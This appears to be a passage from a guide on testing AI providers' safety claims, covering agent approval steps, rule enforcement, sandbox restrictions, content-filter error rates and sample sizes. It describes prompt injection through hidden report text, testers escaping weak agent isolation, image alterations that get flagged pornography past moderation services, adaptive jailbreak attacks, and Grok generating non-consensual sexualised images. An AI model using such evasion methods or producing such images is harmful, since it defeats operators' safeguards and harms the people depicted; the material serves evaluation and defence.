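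The agent's development team told the testers that a user who tags a report is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the agent had not proposed any action when the user tagged the report, and it could read text in the report that the user could not see on the page. An outsider able to file a report could therefore influence what the agent did, and the user who triggered it would have had no reason to object.

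The next protection was a set of rules that compared each command with fixed text patterns. If a command matched an allowed pattern, the assistant did not check it against the forbidden ones. Some permitted programs could also start other programs, as in Li's study. The isolation behind the rules was weak enough that the testers could connect to an outside server and reach storage containing copies of other repositories. The company's monitoring did not flag any of this because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

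The second system let users build chatbots and give them tools. It was meant to run users' own code, so this was not in itself a fault. However, the container did not restrict outbound traffic, held sensitive files, and kept data from one session available in later ones. A debugging page also let users run their tools without going through the language model, so the model could not block them by refusing. An evaluator who tests a permission only by chatting with the agent would miss a route like this.

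Eykholt and colleagues conclude that user approval is not a reliable security boundary. Two unnamed products are a narrow basis for such a general conclusion, and the approval step in the first was unusually weak because it came so early. But other evidence also supports their conclusion. In the Anthropic study of planted commands, only 143 of 1,053 testers refused the dangerous command, even though they could see it in the prompt.

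A claim that "a person approves every action" can therefore be true yet offer little protection, so the evaluator should test whether the approval step takes place and report separately how much the person could see. The basic tests are to reject an approval prompt, to leave one unanswered, and to approve an action once and then request a similar one with a different recipient. In each test, the evaluator compares the screen and the log with what the service actually did. Whether a recorded confirmation proves that someone approved the action depends on who wrote the record, as in Zhao's email example.

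### Rules in a prompt and rules in software

Hong and colleagues compared rules stated only in the system prompt with rules that code also enforces. They used three sets of tasks: 50 in airline customer service, 100 for an in-car assistant and 300 involving medical records. The prompt contained the full policy in every condition. In the enforced condition, the tools also rejected any call that broke a rule the researchers had put into code.

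In the prompt-only condition, the same checks ran silently and recorded violations without blocking them. Some checks needed information that the original tool did not request, such as the identity of the customer cancelling a ticket. To get it without influencing the agent, the researchers paused the run, went back one step and asked the model to repeat the call with the extra detail. They then resumed the original run. Evaluators who control the tools can use silent checks like these to see what a rule would have blocked while the agent behaves as if the rule were absent.

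| Tasks and model | Runs with a violation, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed, rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records with hostile users, GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

On the airline tasks, GPT-4o committed violations in 52% of runs, compared with 20% for the stronger GPT-5. The researchers could not determine whether another 10% of GPT-5's runs contained violations, so its true rate is between 20% and 30%. Newer models may well do better.

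With enforcement, Hong and colleagues report no violations of the rules they put into code. They did not measure this result but say it holds "by construction", because the check that defines a violation also blocks it. If a check contained a mistake, it would miss the same violation with or without enforcement. An evaluator testing a provider's claim of enforcement therefore needs a separate way to detect violations, such as comparing the booking database before and after each run. The in-car benchmark's own score for following the policy, which rose from 0.83 to 0.97, offers some independent evidence. That score relies partly on a language model's judgement, and the remaining shortfall could come from the model's mistakes or from rules that the code did not enforce.

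The agents completed more tasks with enforcement in every comparison, although on the airline tasks the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.18 for GPT-4o and 1.00 for GPT-5). The gain on the medical tasks is also less certain than it appears in the table. With the benchmark's original general-purpose tools and no enforcement, the agent completed 64% of them, and the difference between that and 67% could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that enforcement may help because a rejected call returns an explanation of the broken rule, which lets the agent try something permitted.

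Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 relevant rules in the three policies, nearly all with simple checks. This share is only a rough guide, since a language model wrote most of the medical policy. The remaining rules mostly concerned tone, invented information, the order of a conversation, or matters of ordinary judgement, such as whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation. A provider's claim to enforce its policy may therefore be true of the refund limit but not of rules like these. When testing the refund limit, the evaluator should concentrate on cases at the edge of the rule and on other ways to carry out the same action. Rules that rely on the model to follow them need many repeated test runs.

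### What enforcement costs

Customers may loosen restrictions that get in the way of legitimate work, and then they are no longer using the protection as the provider describes it. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much restrictions interfere with the work of 12 coding agents, each consisting of a model and a harness. Their tool, Boundary-Bench, released in August 2026, adds restrictions to an existing set of 89 tasks. Each agent attempted each task three times at three levels of restriction. At the first level, the agent had full control of the machine, and at the second it ran as an ordinary user. At the strictest level, it could also reach only a fixed list of web domains and write only to a small set of folders.

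Such a comparison is worthless if a restriction silently fails to start. Boundary-Bench therefore uses probes to check the restrictions before each run. Some attempt a forbidden operation directly, some try to get around the restriction, and others confirm that permitted operations still work. If a required probe fails, the tool discards the attempt and starts again in a fresh sandbox, so the failure never counts against the agent. This is much like running a permission table automatically. The probes show only that the restrictions were active at the start, so an evaluator testing a security claim should repeat them after the run.

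Under the strictest policy, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose, by 16.0% to 167.3%. The agent built on Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success and the largest rise in cost. The agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success, and its cost rose by 21.4%. With three attempts per task, small differences between agents may be due to chance.

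Part of the loss was unavoidable because seven tasks required something the strictest policy forbids. The other 82 each had a permitted solution. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50, and the researchers wrote new ones for 32. Excluding the seven impossible tasks reduces the losses to between 2.4 and 13.5 points.

The graders also caused some apparent failures. On five tasks they required details that the policy prohibited and the task did not need, such as installing a tool in one specific location. Relaxing these requirements raised success on one task under the strictest policy from zero to 80.6%. An evaluator who tests whether allowed actions still work can make the same mistake by checking for the result in only one place.

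On the 82 solvable tasks, agents rarely gave up early when restricted. Most of the additional failures came from running out of time or finishing with a wrong solution. The researchers also ran two tasks 100 times each with and without the strictest policy, using an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna. The policy roughly tripled the median cost of both tasks, although the success rate hardly changed on one of them. Nearly all of the increase in cost came from workarounds, in which the agent rebuilt blocked software from its source code or found substitute data.

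Davidovich and colleagues measured only how much these restrictions hindered agents, not whether they would stop an attacker. Hong and colleagues found that agents did no worse under enforcement. The results may differ because the two experiments restricted agents differently. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the rules blocked individual calls that broke the policy, and the agent received an explanation. Boundary-Bench closed off resources that many tasks normally use, and the agent received only an ordinary system error. Neither study tested whether clearly explaining each denial would have made the stricter environment easier to work in.

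## Testing content filters

Unlike most permission rules, a content filter has to classify text or images by their meaning. An evaluator therefore measures how often it wrongly blocks and how often it wrongly allows the kind of content the provider's claim covers.

### What a filter claim has to specify

To test the claim "our filter blocks harmful content", an evaluator needs to know which categories count as harmful, and in which languages and media the filter looks for each one. OpenAI's omni-moderation is a free service that other companies use to screen what their users post. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI documents sexual content, violence and self-harm as categories it detects in images, but hate and harassment only in text. An evaluator who submitted hateful images and counted each one that passed as a failure would be testing a claim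 OpenAI didn't make.

The claim also needs a severity threshold. Google Cloud SafeSearch rates each image in categories such as "adult" and "violence" on a scale from very unlikely to very likely. Amazon Rekognition returns labels such as "Graphic Violence" with a confidence score. With both services, the customer picks the cutoff for blocking an image. A low cutoff catches more harmful images but also blocks more harmless ones.

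An input filter checks the user's request, and an output filter checks the reply. An innocent-looking request can lead to a harmful reply, so if the provider claims only to screen requests, a harmful reply does not by itself refute the claim.

Some filters block content and others only label it. All three of these services return labels or scores, and the customer decides what to do with them. If a photo-sharing site uses one of these services and promises to block nudity, the evaluator has to upload the test images to the site itself, because the site might not block an image that the service labeled correctly.

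A provider that specified these details might claim, "With default settings, version 5 of the chatbot withholds any reply in English or Spanish that our published guide rates as severe violence." The claim would not cover a French reply, a picture or a reply that the guide rates as moderate. As with a sandbox, the model may decline a request before the filter has anything to withhold, so testing the filter alone requires the filter's log or a way to submit text to it directly.

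### Missed harm and false alarms

A filter's missed-harm rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. Providers may instead report accuracy, the share of all items the filter handles correctly. When harmful items are rare, accuracy can be high even if the filter misses most of them.

Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 messages through a filter, and 20 of them are harmful:

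| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| **Harmless** | 10 | 970 | 980 |

The filter classifies 978 of the 1,000 messages correctly, so its accuracy is 97.8%. But it misses 12 of the 20 harmful ones, a missed-harm rate of 60%. A filter that blocked nothing would have a slightly higher accuracy, 98%. The low false-alarm rate, about 1%, can also mislead, because 10 of the 18 messages the filter blocks are harmless.

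Accuracy also changes with the share of harmful items. If half of the 1,000 messages were harmful and the two error rates stayed the same, accuracy would fall to about 69.5%. An evaluator who reports the two rates separately can therefore use a test set with many more harmful items than real traffic contains, which gives a steadier estimate of the missed-harm rate.

Three filters that anyone can download show how far apart the rates can be. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, ran them on 13 public datasets, taking up to 6,000 items from each. The items included harmful requests, attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, prompt injections, attempts to extract hidden information, and harmless messages. Each dataset counts equally in these averages:

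| Filter | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Missed-harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 10% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 7% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 69% | 6% | 49% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard has the highest accuracy, but it misses more harmful items than Qwen3Guard. These figures don't show that any developer broke a promise, because the researchers did not sort the datasets by what each developer had claimed. For example, a filter designed only to catch violent or sexual requests would score badly on prompt injections.

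### Languages and groups

A single missed-harm rate can hide large differences between users. Suppose a filter misses 45 of 900 harmful posts in English and 40 of 100 in Swahili. Its overall missed-harm rate is 8.5%, which describes neither language well. If the provider claims to support both languages, the evaluator should calculate the missed-harm and false-alarm rates for each, using posts labelled by native speakers. Translating an English test set is cheaper, but translation can make a threat milder or turn an insult into nonsense.

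A filter can let through abuse aimed at a group and also block that group's own conversations about the abuse. An evaluator who looked only for missed abuse would not notice the blocked conversations. Alecci and colleagues note that most earlier evaluations of commercial moderation dealt with text, and that some examined bias and differences in wording. They cite *Lost in Moderation*, a 2025 audit by David Hartmann and others of how commercial services over- and under-moderate hate speech aimed at particular groups.

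### Three image-moderation services

Alecci and colleagues tested whether small changes to an image would alter the verdicts of omni-moderation, Rekognition and SafeSearch. They sent the services about 600,000 queries. To compare the three, they randomly chose 1,000 images from a large collection built for detecting pornography, a category that all three cover. They applied seven simple alterations that required no knowledge of the service. Three changed the colours in a fixed way, and four added blur or noise at adjustable strength.

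The researchers first sent each service the original image. If the service flagged it, they sent the altered version and counted how often the verdict changed to safe. They compared against the service's first verdict instead of the collection's labels because such labels may be wrong or follow a different policy from the provider's.

For the adjustable alterations, they set a minimum similarity to the original, because enough blur or noise will destroy any picture. The last column below gives the result for one kind of noise at a similarity of at least 0.6, where 1 means identical.

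| Service | Originals flagged, of 1,000 | Flagged images that passed after the most effective colour change | Flagged images that passed after added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 962 | 44.0% | 45.5% |
| Google Cloud SafeSearch | 985 | 6.3% | 31.7% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 912 | 8.1% | 30.4% |

The colour change got about 423 images past Amazon's service, 62 past Google's and 74 past OpenAI's. The other two colour changes had little effect on any of the three, with rates between 0.8% and 4.2%.

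The comparison depends partly on cutoffs that the researchers chose, and customers with different cutoffs would get different rates. The researchers counted an image as flagged by Amazon if Rekognition returned any label, and as flagged by Google if SafeSearch rated at least one relevant category likely or very likely.

To see whether the kind of content matters, Alecci and colleagues ran two more datasets through OpenAI's service alone, because it is free. They used 3,010 images from UnsafeBench, which sorts images by kind of harm, and kept only the three categories that OpenAI documents for images. The service flagged 704 of them, and the most effective colour change got 34.7% of the flagged images past the filter, compared with 8.1% for the pornographic images. Altered images of self-harm passed most often, followed by sexual content and then, at most levels of similarity, violence.

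The second dataset contained 11,605 memes, many of which express hatred through a combination of text and picture. OpenAI's service flagged 11.5% of them. The rest cannot be counted as missed harm, because the set includes harmless memes and OpenAI does not claim to detect hate in images. The service presumably flagged the 11.5% under some other category. After the colour change, 21.5% of the flagged memes passed, which shows that the service's verdicts on memes are unstable but does not measure how well it detects hate.

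The study did not measure false alarms. It counted only images that the service had flagged before they were altered, so a service that flagged every image would have had a perfect score. An evaluator who reuses the method should also apply the same alterations to harmless images.

Without the similarity limit, one kind of noise got every flagged pornographic image past OpenAI's service at some tested strength. This result may overstate the filter's weakness, because some of those images could have been damaged beyond recognition and would no longer be harmful.

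These failures are weaknesses that customers should know about, but they do not contradict the providers' documentation as Alecci and colleagues describe it. The providers list categories, file types and output formats. They give no detection rate and do not promise that the verdict will stay the same if the image is altered. If a platform used one of these services as its only check and told parents that it "blocks all nudity", one altered picture that got through would refute that claim.

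The researchers conclude that no such service should be the only barrier, and their results support that conclusion. They also present the study as a test of whether newer moderation services, built on large general-purpose models, are more robust than older classifiers. The evidence for that comparison is thin because only OpenAI discloses what its service is built on.

### Why a fixed test set overstates protection

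Someone who uploads a prohibited picture by accident faces the filter once, but someone determined to get one past it can keep trying. If each attempt had a 2% chance of getting through, a test that sends each item once would report a missed-harm rate of 2%, while a person who made 100 independent attempts would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

A second weakness of fixed test sets is that their items usually predate the filter, so nobody wrote them to defeat it, and the provider may have trained the filter on them.

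*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security (2018)*, a paper on image classifiers, states that any proposal for a defence must include an attempt at an adaptive attack. It also recommends counting an attack on an item as successful if any of the methods tried gets that item through. If two methods each get a different 10 of 100 items past a filter, each method's success rate is 10%, but an attacker who can choose the method for each item gets 20% through. Alecci and colleagues report results for each of their seven alterations separately, so an attacker who can try all seven would probably succeed more often than their table suggests. If the provider changes the filter after a test, the evaluator has to design new attempts for the new version, because replaying the old ones shows only whether the provider fixed those.

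Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere applied this standard to language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which appeared in October 2025 and later at the USENIX Security conference. They retested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks (attempts to get forbidden answers out of a model) and some against prompt injection. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

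The original figures may well have been accurate for the attacks that the designers tried but, like Anthropic's figures for auto mode, they did not hold for other attacks. The retest doesn't show that 90% of attacks on a commercial filter succeed, or that an ordinary user could repeat the results, because the defences came from research papers and the attackers used considerable resources.

The number of rounds matters too. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model sees how an agent responded and changes its approach in the next round. When they scored only the first round, between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded. A single-round test doesn't measure what an attacker can do with feedback.

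A fixed set of attacks is still useful. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections (2025)*, on Google's Gemini models, describes non-adaptive attacks as valuable for establishing a baseline. The evaluator can rerun the set after every release to see whether a filter has got worse, and can also use the baseline to check the adaptive test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses (2020)* warns that an adaptive attack should almost always do substantially better than one that ignores the defence. If it doesn't, the tester has probably designed a poor attack, and the result is not good evidence that the filter works.

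The threat model determines whether the evaluator needs an adaptive test. If a school buys a filter to keep pupils from stumbling on violent pictures, a fixed test set that resembles ordinary browsing is close to what the claim covers. If the provider claims that the filter stops people trying to get around it, a fixed test set can refute the claim but can't support it.

### Measuring how much a filter slows an attacker

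A provider might reply that every filter can be beaten eventually, and that a filter is useful if it makes misuse slower or riskier. Someone who needs three weeks to get past it may give up, or lose their account first. This is a reasonable defence of a filter, though not of a claim that the filter "prevents" misuse. It also needs to be tested by measuring how much the filter slows misuse or adds risk. In the image study, a person could alter thousands of pictures automatically with almost no effort or expense, so those filters did little to make misuse harder.

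The UK AI Security Institute has proposed a way to organise such evidence. AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* addresses developers and sets out five steps:

1. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes.
2. It lists the safeguards. Some keep users from getting harmful output, some keep certain people from using the system at all, and some keep the others working over time.
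3. It gathers evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, for example from red-teaming, fixed datasets or automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of this evidence or review it.
4. It plans regular reassessments, because people will find new ways around the safeguards.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to.

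In the first step, the Institute suggests that developers turn their usage policies into requirements. For example, a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such attacks. An outside evaluator can't make this change for the developer, because a rule for customers is not a claim about what the service does. The Institute also sees value in developers sharing the final justification with third parties and publishing a redacted version. This would give outside evaluators such a claim, which most providers have not written.

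The fifth step is the hardest, because a developer cannot decide whether to release a product from a red-team result alone. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes one way to decide. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example, a hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm from novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

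The developer hires a red team and gives it a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative. For each tester, the developer records how many requests they got the assistant to fulfil and how long they spent evading the safeguards. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unprotected model would give. The developer doesn't ban testers' accounts, since bans would keep interrupting the exercise. Instead, it tells testers when they would have been banned and adds to their recorded time the time a separate team needed to get a new account.

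AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the next part, an "uplift model", as the link between these measurements and an estimate of risk. The model calculates the expected harm per year as

R = a × D × ∫ P(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function *f(t)* describes how much time people put into an attempt, and *P(t)* is the probability that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. The developer calculates R once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the added risk. (The printed formula for the world without the assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

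The red team's results enter through the success curve. If a novice makes *Q* requests per day, then *r* requests take *r/Q* days with an unprotected assistant. The safeguards add *E(r)* days of evasion, so

P_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = P_unprotected(r/Q)

In other words, the novice reaches the same chance of success, but later.

As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 50 attempts a year, each lasts 60 days, and a successful one causes $10 million of damage. Without any assistant, 1% succeed, so the expected damage is $5 million a year. With an unprotected assistant, 4% succeed, and the expected damage rises to $20 million. The developer then adds safeguards, and the red team finds that a novice would spend 30 of the 60 days evading them. That leaves 30 days of useful help, and experts estimate that 30 days with the unprotected assistant would give a 1.8% chance of success. The expected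 damage is then $9 million, so the added risk is $4 million instead of $15 million. If the developer's limit on added risk is $6 million, it can release the protected assistant but not the unprotected one.

A month later, someone publishes a trick that cuts the evasion time to 5 days. With 55 days of useful help, the chance of success rises to, say, 3.6%. The added risk becomes $13 million, and the developer has to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

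Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model:

1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and the attempts are spread evenly over the year.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant.
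6. They aim for a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing meaningful from more.

They acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose the inputs so that any error exaggerates the risk. That is harder for some assumptions than for others. Under the fifth, for example, people keep trying to use the assistant however long evasion takes. If evasion took 55 of the 60 days in the invented case, the formula could give a lower chance of success with the assistant than without it, and so a negative added risk. Real people would presumably stop using the assistant, and the added risk would be close to zero.

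The argument also requires the red team to be at least as capable and well funded as the novices, and the tested safeguards to be no stronger than the released ones. The developer must keep testing after release and correct any problem within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden collapse of the safeguards. With their example values, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a correction within one month would come in time. They call the one-month period arbitrary, and it would be far too long for a harm that someone could cause in a few days. The argument doesn't work well when a handful of answers is enough to do serious damage.

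Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain values. Most of its inputs are expert estimates. A red team can measure evasion time, but testing the filter cannot show how many people will try to cause harm or how much damage they would do. The measurement of evasion time is the most useful part for an evaluator, because a provider could turn it into a testable claim, such as "a skilled tester needs at least 40 hours to get one full answer in this category".

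### Grok's image restrictions

In January 2026, the social media company X announced limits on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after Grok produced many sexualised images of real women and some children without their consent. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters then tested the chatbot. NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent* reprints the full Reuters article, including the counts.

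The reporters, who were in the United States and Britain, submitted photographs of themselves and each other wearing clothes. They asked Grok to alter the pictures in sexualised or humiliating ways, and said that the person pictured had not consented. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
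| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they said that the images would be used to degrade the person. Reuters could not determine whether the lower rate in the second batch came from a change to Grok or from chance. X and xAI did not answer the news agency's detailed questions, and xAI repeatedly sent the standard reply "Legacy Media Lies."

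The results are alarming, but whether they contradict X's claim depends on its wording. X had said that it would block Grok from generating sexualised images in public posts on X, and add restrictions in places "where such content is illegal". The reporters used the chatbot, where the first promise did not apply. They also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing the same flood of such images. This is consistent with the first promise but does not prove that X kept it, because some images may still have appeared in public posts and Reuters published no count of them.

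The results cannot show whether X kept its second promise, because X did not name the places where it applied. Britain is plausibly one of them, since a lawyer told Reuters that people there who create such images without consent can face prosecution, but the counts do not separate the British tests from the American ones. A better test would be to ask X which countries the restrictions covered, then run the same requests from a British account on each of Grok's channels.

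Reuters also sent identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined to produce any images. This suggests that a filter could recognise the requests as harmful. Requests for ordinary edits, such as a new background, would have shown whether these chatbots edit photographs of people at all, and would have helped to explain Grok's failures to respond. Grok called a request inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it gave no answer, showed a generic error or produced pictures of different people, and it wasn't always clear whether a restriction had worked or the service had broken down.

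Other evidence from the same year doesn't establish whether the restrictions worked. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports a think tank's finding that nudity or sexual activity made up an overwhelming majority of the user-generated Grok content it analysed in mid-January. But a share of output doesn't show how many requests a filter stopped, and sexual content is a broader category than images of real people who did not consent. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) relayed *Wired*'s finding that dozens of non-consensual sexual images of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website. An evaluator would need to know when each picture was made, because the January restrictions concerned generating images and pictures made earlier could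 remain online without contradicting them.

Two Democratic attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies in November, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

### When nobody may read the traffic

Reporters can read their own test conversations, but evaluators who want to know how a filter performs on real customers' messages often can't read them, because the company may have promised that no person will. An evaluator might see that the filter blocked 300 of 50,000 messages, but not whether it was right to block them. Planted test messages avoid the privacy problem, but they may not resemble what customers send.

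Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft propose using a second model to check the filter. It predicts from a message and the filter's decision whether that decision was correct. It is trained on public, human-labelled datasets and needs no access to the filter's inner workings. To simulate the move from public data to private traffic, the researchers left out one of their 13 datasets at a time, trained the checking model on the other 12, and tested it on the one left out.

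Trusting Granite Guardian every time would be right for 58% of its decisions, the same as the filter's own accuracy. The best checking model, a version of GPT-5.4 that received instructions and ten labelled examples, correctly judged 84% of them. The best results were 79% for Qwen3Guard, up from 68% with blind trust, and 83% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard, up from 69%. The benefit varied widely between datasets, and for Qwen3Guard two of the three GPT-5.4 versions did better than blind trust on only 6 of the 13 datasets.

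Some of the checking models also estimate the probability that a decision was right. An operator can use these probabilities to accept the decisions most likely to be right and send the rest to a stronger automated filter. With the best checking model for each filter, the operator could accept 24% to 36% of decisions while keeping errors among them to 10%, or 38% to 52% while keeping errors among them to 15%.

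However, the probabilities themselves are unreliable on unfamiliar data. Even for the best combination, they differed from the true rate of correct decisions by about 20 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend the method for ranking decisions but not for estimating a filter's overall accuracy. If a provider claims that its filter catches 95% of harmful messages in customer traffic, an evaluator who has only these scores should return "undecidable".

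Stricter privacy rules weaken the method further. Some forbid even automated processing of the original text, so the researchers tried replacing each message with a scrambled numerical fingerprint. The checking model then beat blind trust by only 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-Safeguard and 1 point for Granite Guardian, and did slightly worse than blind trust for Qwen3Guard. The study used open filters in place of commercial ones, so its figures may not apply to a proprietary service.

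## Judging what the results support

One verified failure refutes an absolute claim, but no number of runs without a failure can prove the claim. If a canary file stays the same in forty runs, the agent may be unable to change it, or it may change it once in a thousand runs. Runs without a failure can support a claim about the failure rate, and the evaluator can calculate how many runs that claim requires.

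### How many clean runs a rate claim needs

Suppose a provider claims that its agent changes files outside the project folder in fewer than 1% of runs. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The evaluator chooses *n* so that this probability is at most 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

An evaluator needs 299 runs without a failure to state with 95% confidence that a service's failure rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to state that it is below 0.1%. For the 299-run test, this means that a service with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% probability of being true, because that probability also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test.

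Some tests will produce a few failures. At a rate of exactly 1%, seven or more failures in 299 runs would occur only about 3% of the time, so the evaluator can assign the three verdicts as follows:

| Failures in 299 runs | Verdict on "fewer than 1%" |
|---|---|
| 0 | Supported |
| 1 to 6 | Undecidable |
| 7 or more | Contradicted |

A plan that allows one failure needs 473 runs, and the evaluator has to choose it before the first run.

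Claims of improvement need larger tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a test needs about 3,679 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The largest of the eight test suites in that paper has 2,100 prompts.

Testing can't practically show that failures are very rare, since supporting a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 299,572 runs without a failure. Kaur also shows that clean runs do less to distinguish between two failure rates when both are low. For example, 520 clean runs multiply the odds in favour of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate by about 14, but multiply the odds in favour of 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3.

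One failure in 520 runs suggests that the true failure rate is closer to 0.5% than to 1%, because the evaluator would expect about five failures at 1%. But the same failure would refute a claim that the agent "cannot" fail in this way.

### Repeated attempts

A small failure rate adds up with use, as it does with repeated attempts on a filter. If each task has an independent chance p of failure, the chance of at least one failure in N tasks is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At a 1% failure rate, a company that gives the agent 100 tasks a day would see at least one failure on about 63% of days.

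The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of failing, but some prompts fail far more often than others. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave two small open models 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. With five responses per prompt, 7.50% of the responses from Qwen 2.5 7B were unsafe, and 771 prompts produced at least one unsafe response. With 150 responses per prompt, the rate was almost the same (7.54%), but 1,554 prompts produced at least one unsafe response. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the average rate, but they missed about half of the prompts that failed in the larger test.

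If every prompt had been equally likely to fail, at 7.5% per response, practically all would have failed at least once in 150 responses. Only 27% did, so the failures were concentrated in certain prompts.

An evaluator with a limited budget can concentrate extra runs on the prompts that seem most likely to fail. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model on the first five responses to predict which of the apparently safe prompts would fail later. The 10% of prompts that this model ranked riskiest contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma 3n E4B. The extra runs help find failures, but the evaluator should leave them out of the overall failure rate, because choosing risky prompts would inflate it.

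Some of the hidden failures may not be real. A language model graded the responses, and one of the researchers checked a sample of 200 by hand. About a fifth of the responses in that sample that the model had marked as failures were not failures. A single mistaken mark among a prompt's 150 responses was enough to count the prompt as failing.

### Many runs from few prompts

The figure of 299 also assumes independent runs. Thirty runs of one prompt are not independent, because a prompt that gets a safe response once will probably get one again. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. The effective sample size is the total number of runs divided by the design effect.

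Suppose an evaluator runs 10 prompts 30 times each and assumes a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 300 runs provide about as much information as 44 independent runs. If none of the 300 runs fails, the evaluator can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 6.6%, whereas 300 independent runs would put it below about 1%.

Repeating the same prompts more times barely helps. If the correlation between runs of the same prompt is 0.2, each prompt is worth at most five independent runs however often the evaluator repeats it, so ten prompts are worth at most 50. Running 300 different prompts once each is much better, provided they aren't paraphrases of a few originals.

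The 6.6% bound is rough. Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the formula for independent runs is only a first approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from prompt to prompt. With the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 3.3%. If each prompt either always failed or never did, the ten prompts would count as ten runs, and the bound would be about 26%.

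The evaluator cannot estimate the correlation from a clean test, because every run had the same result. The estimate has to come from other data, such as the protection-off runs, where the correlation may differ. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, reports a correlation of 0.258 within prompts, which reduced 2,400 runs to the equivalent of 407 independent ones. That suggests 0.2 is not too high, but the study did not examine security failures.

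Standard error bars can understate the uncertainty. When a test finds no failures, for example, the usual formula gives a failure rate of 0% plus or minus 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compares several methods on small tests whose questions fall into related groups. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the grouping gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should.

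Kaur describes how the model card for Claude 2 leaves the unit of counting unclear. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal, but it had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were more harmful. A reader can estimate that between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts lead to such a response, but can't estimate the share of responses that are more harmful, which a customer would want to know.

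### When the grader makes mistakes

A script that compares two copies of a file rarely makes a mistake, but when a test depends on the meaning of a reply, the oracle is often a language model. This model is called a grader, and its mistakes change the measured rate. The grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean runs it leaves unflagged.

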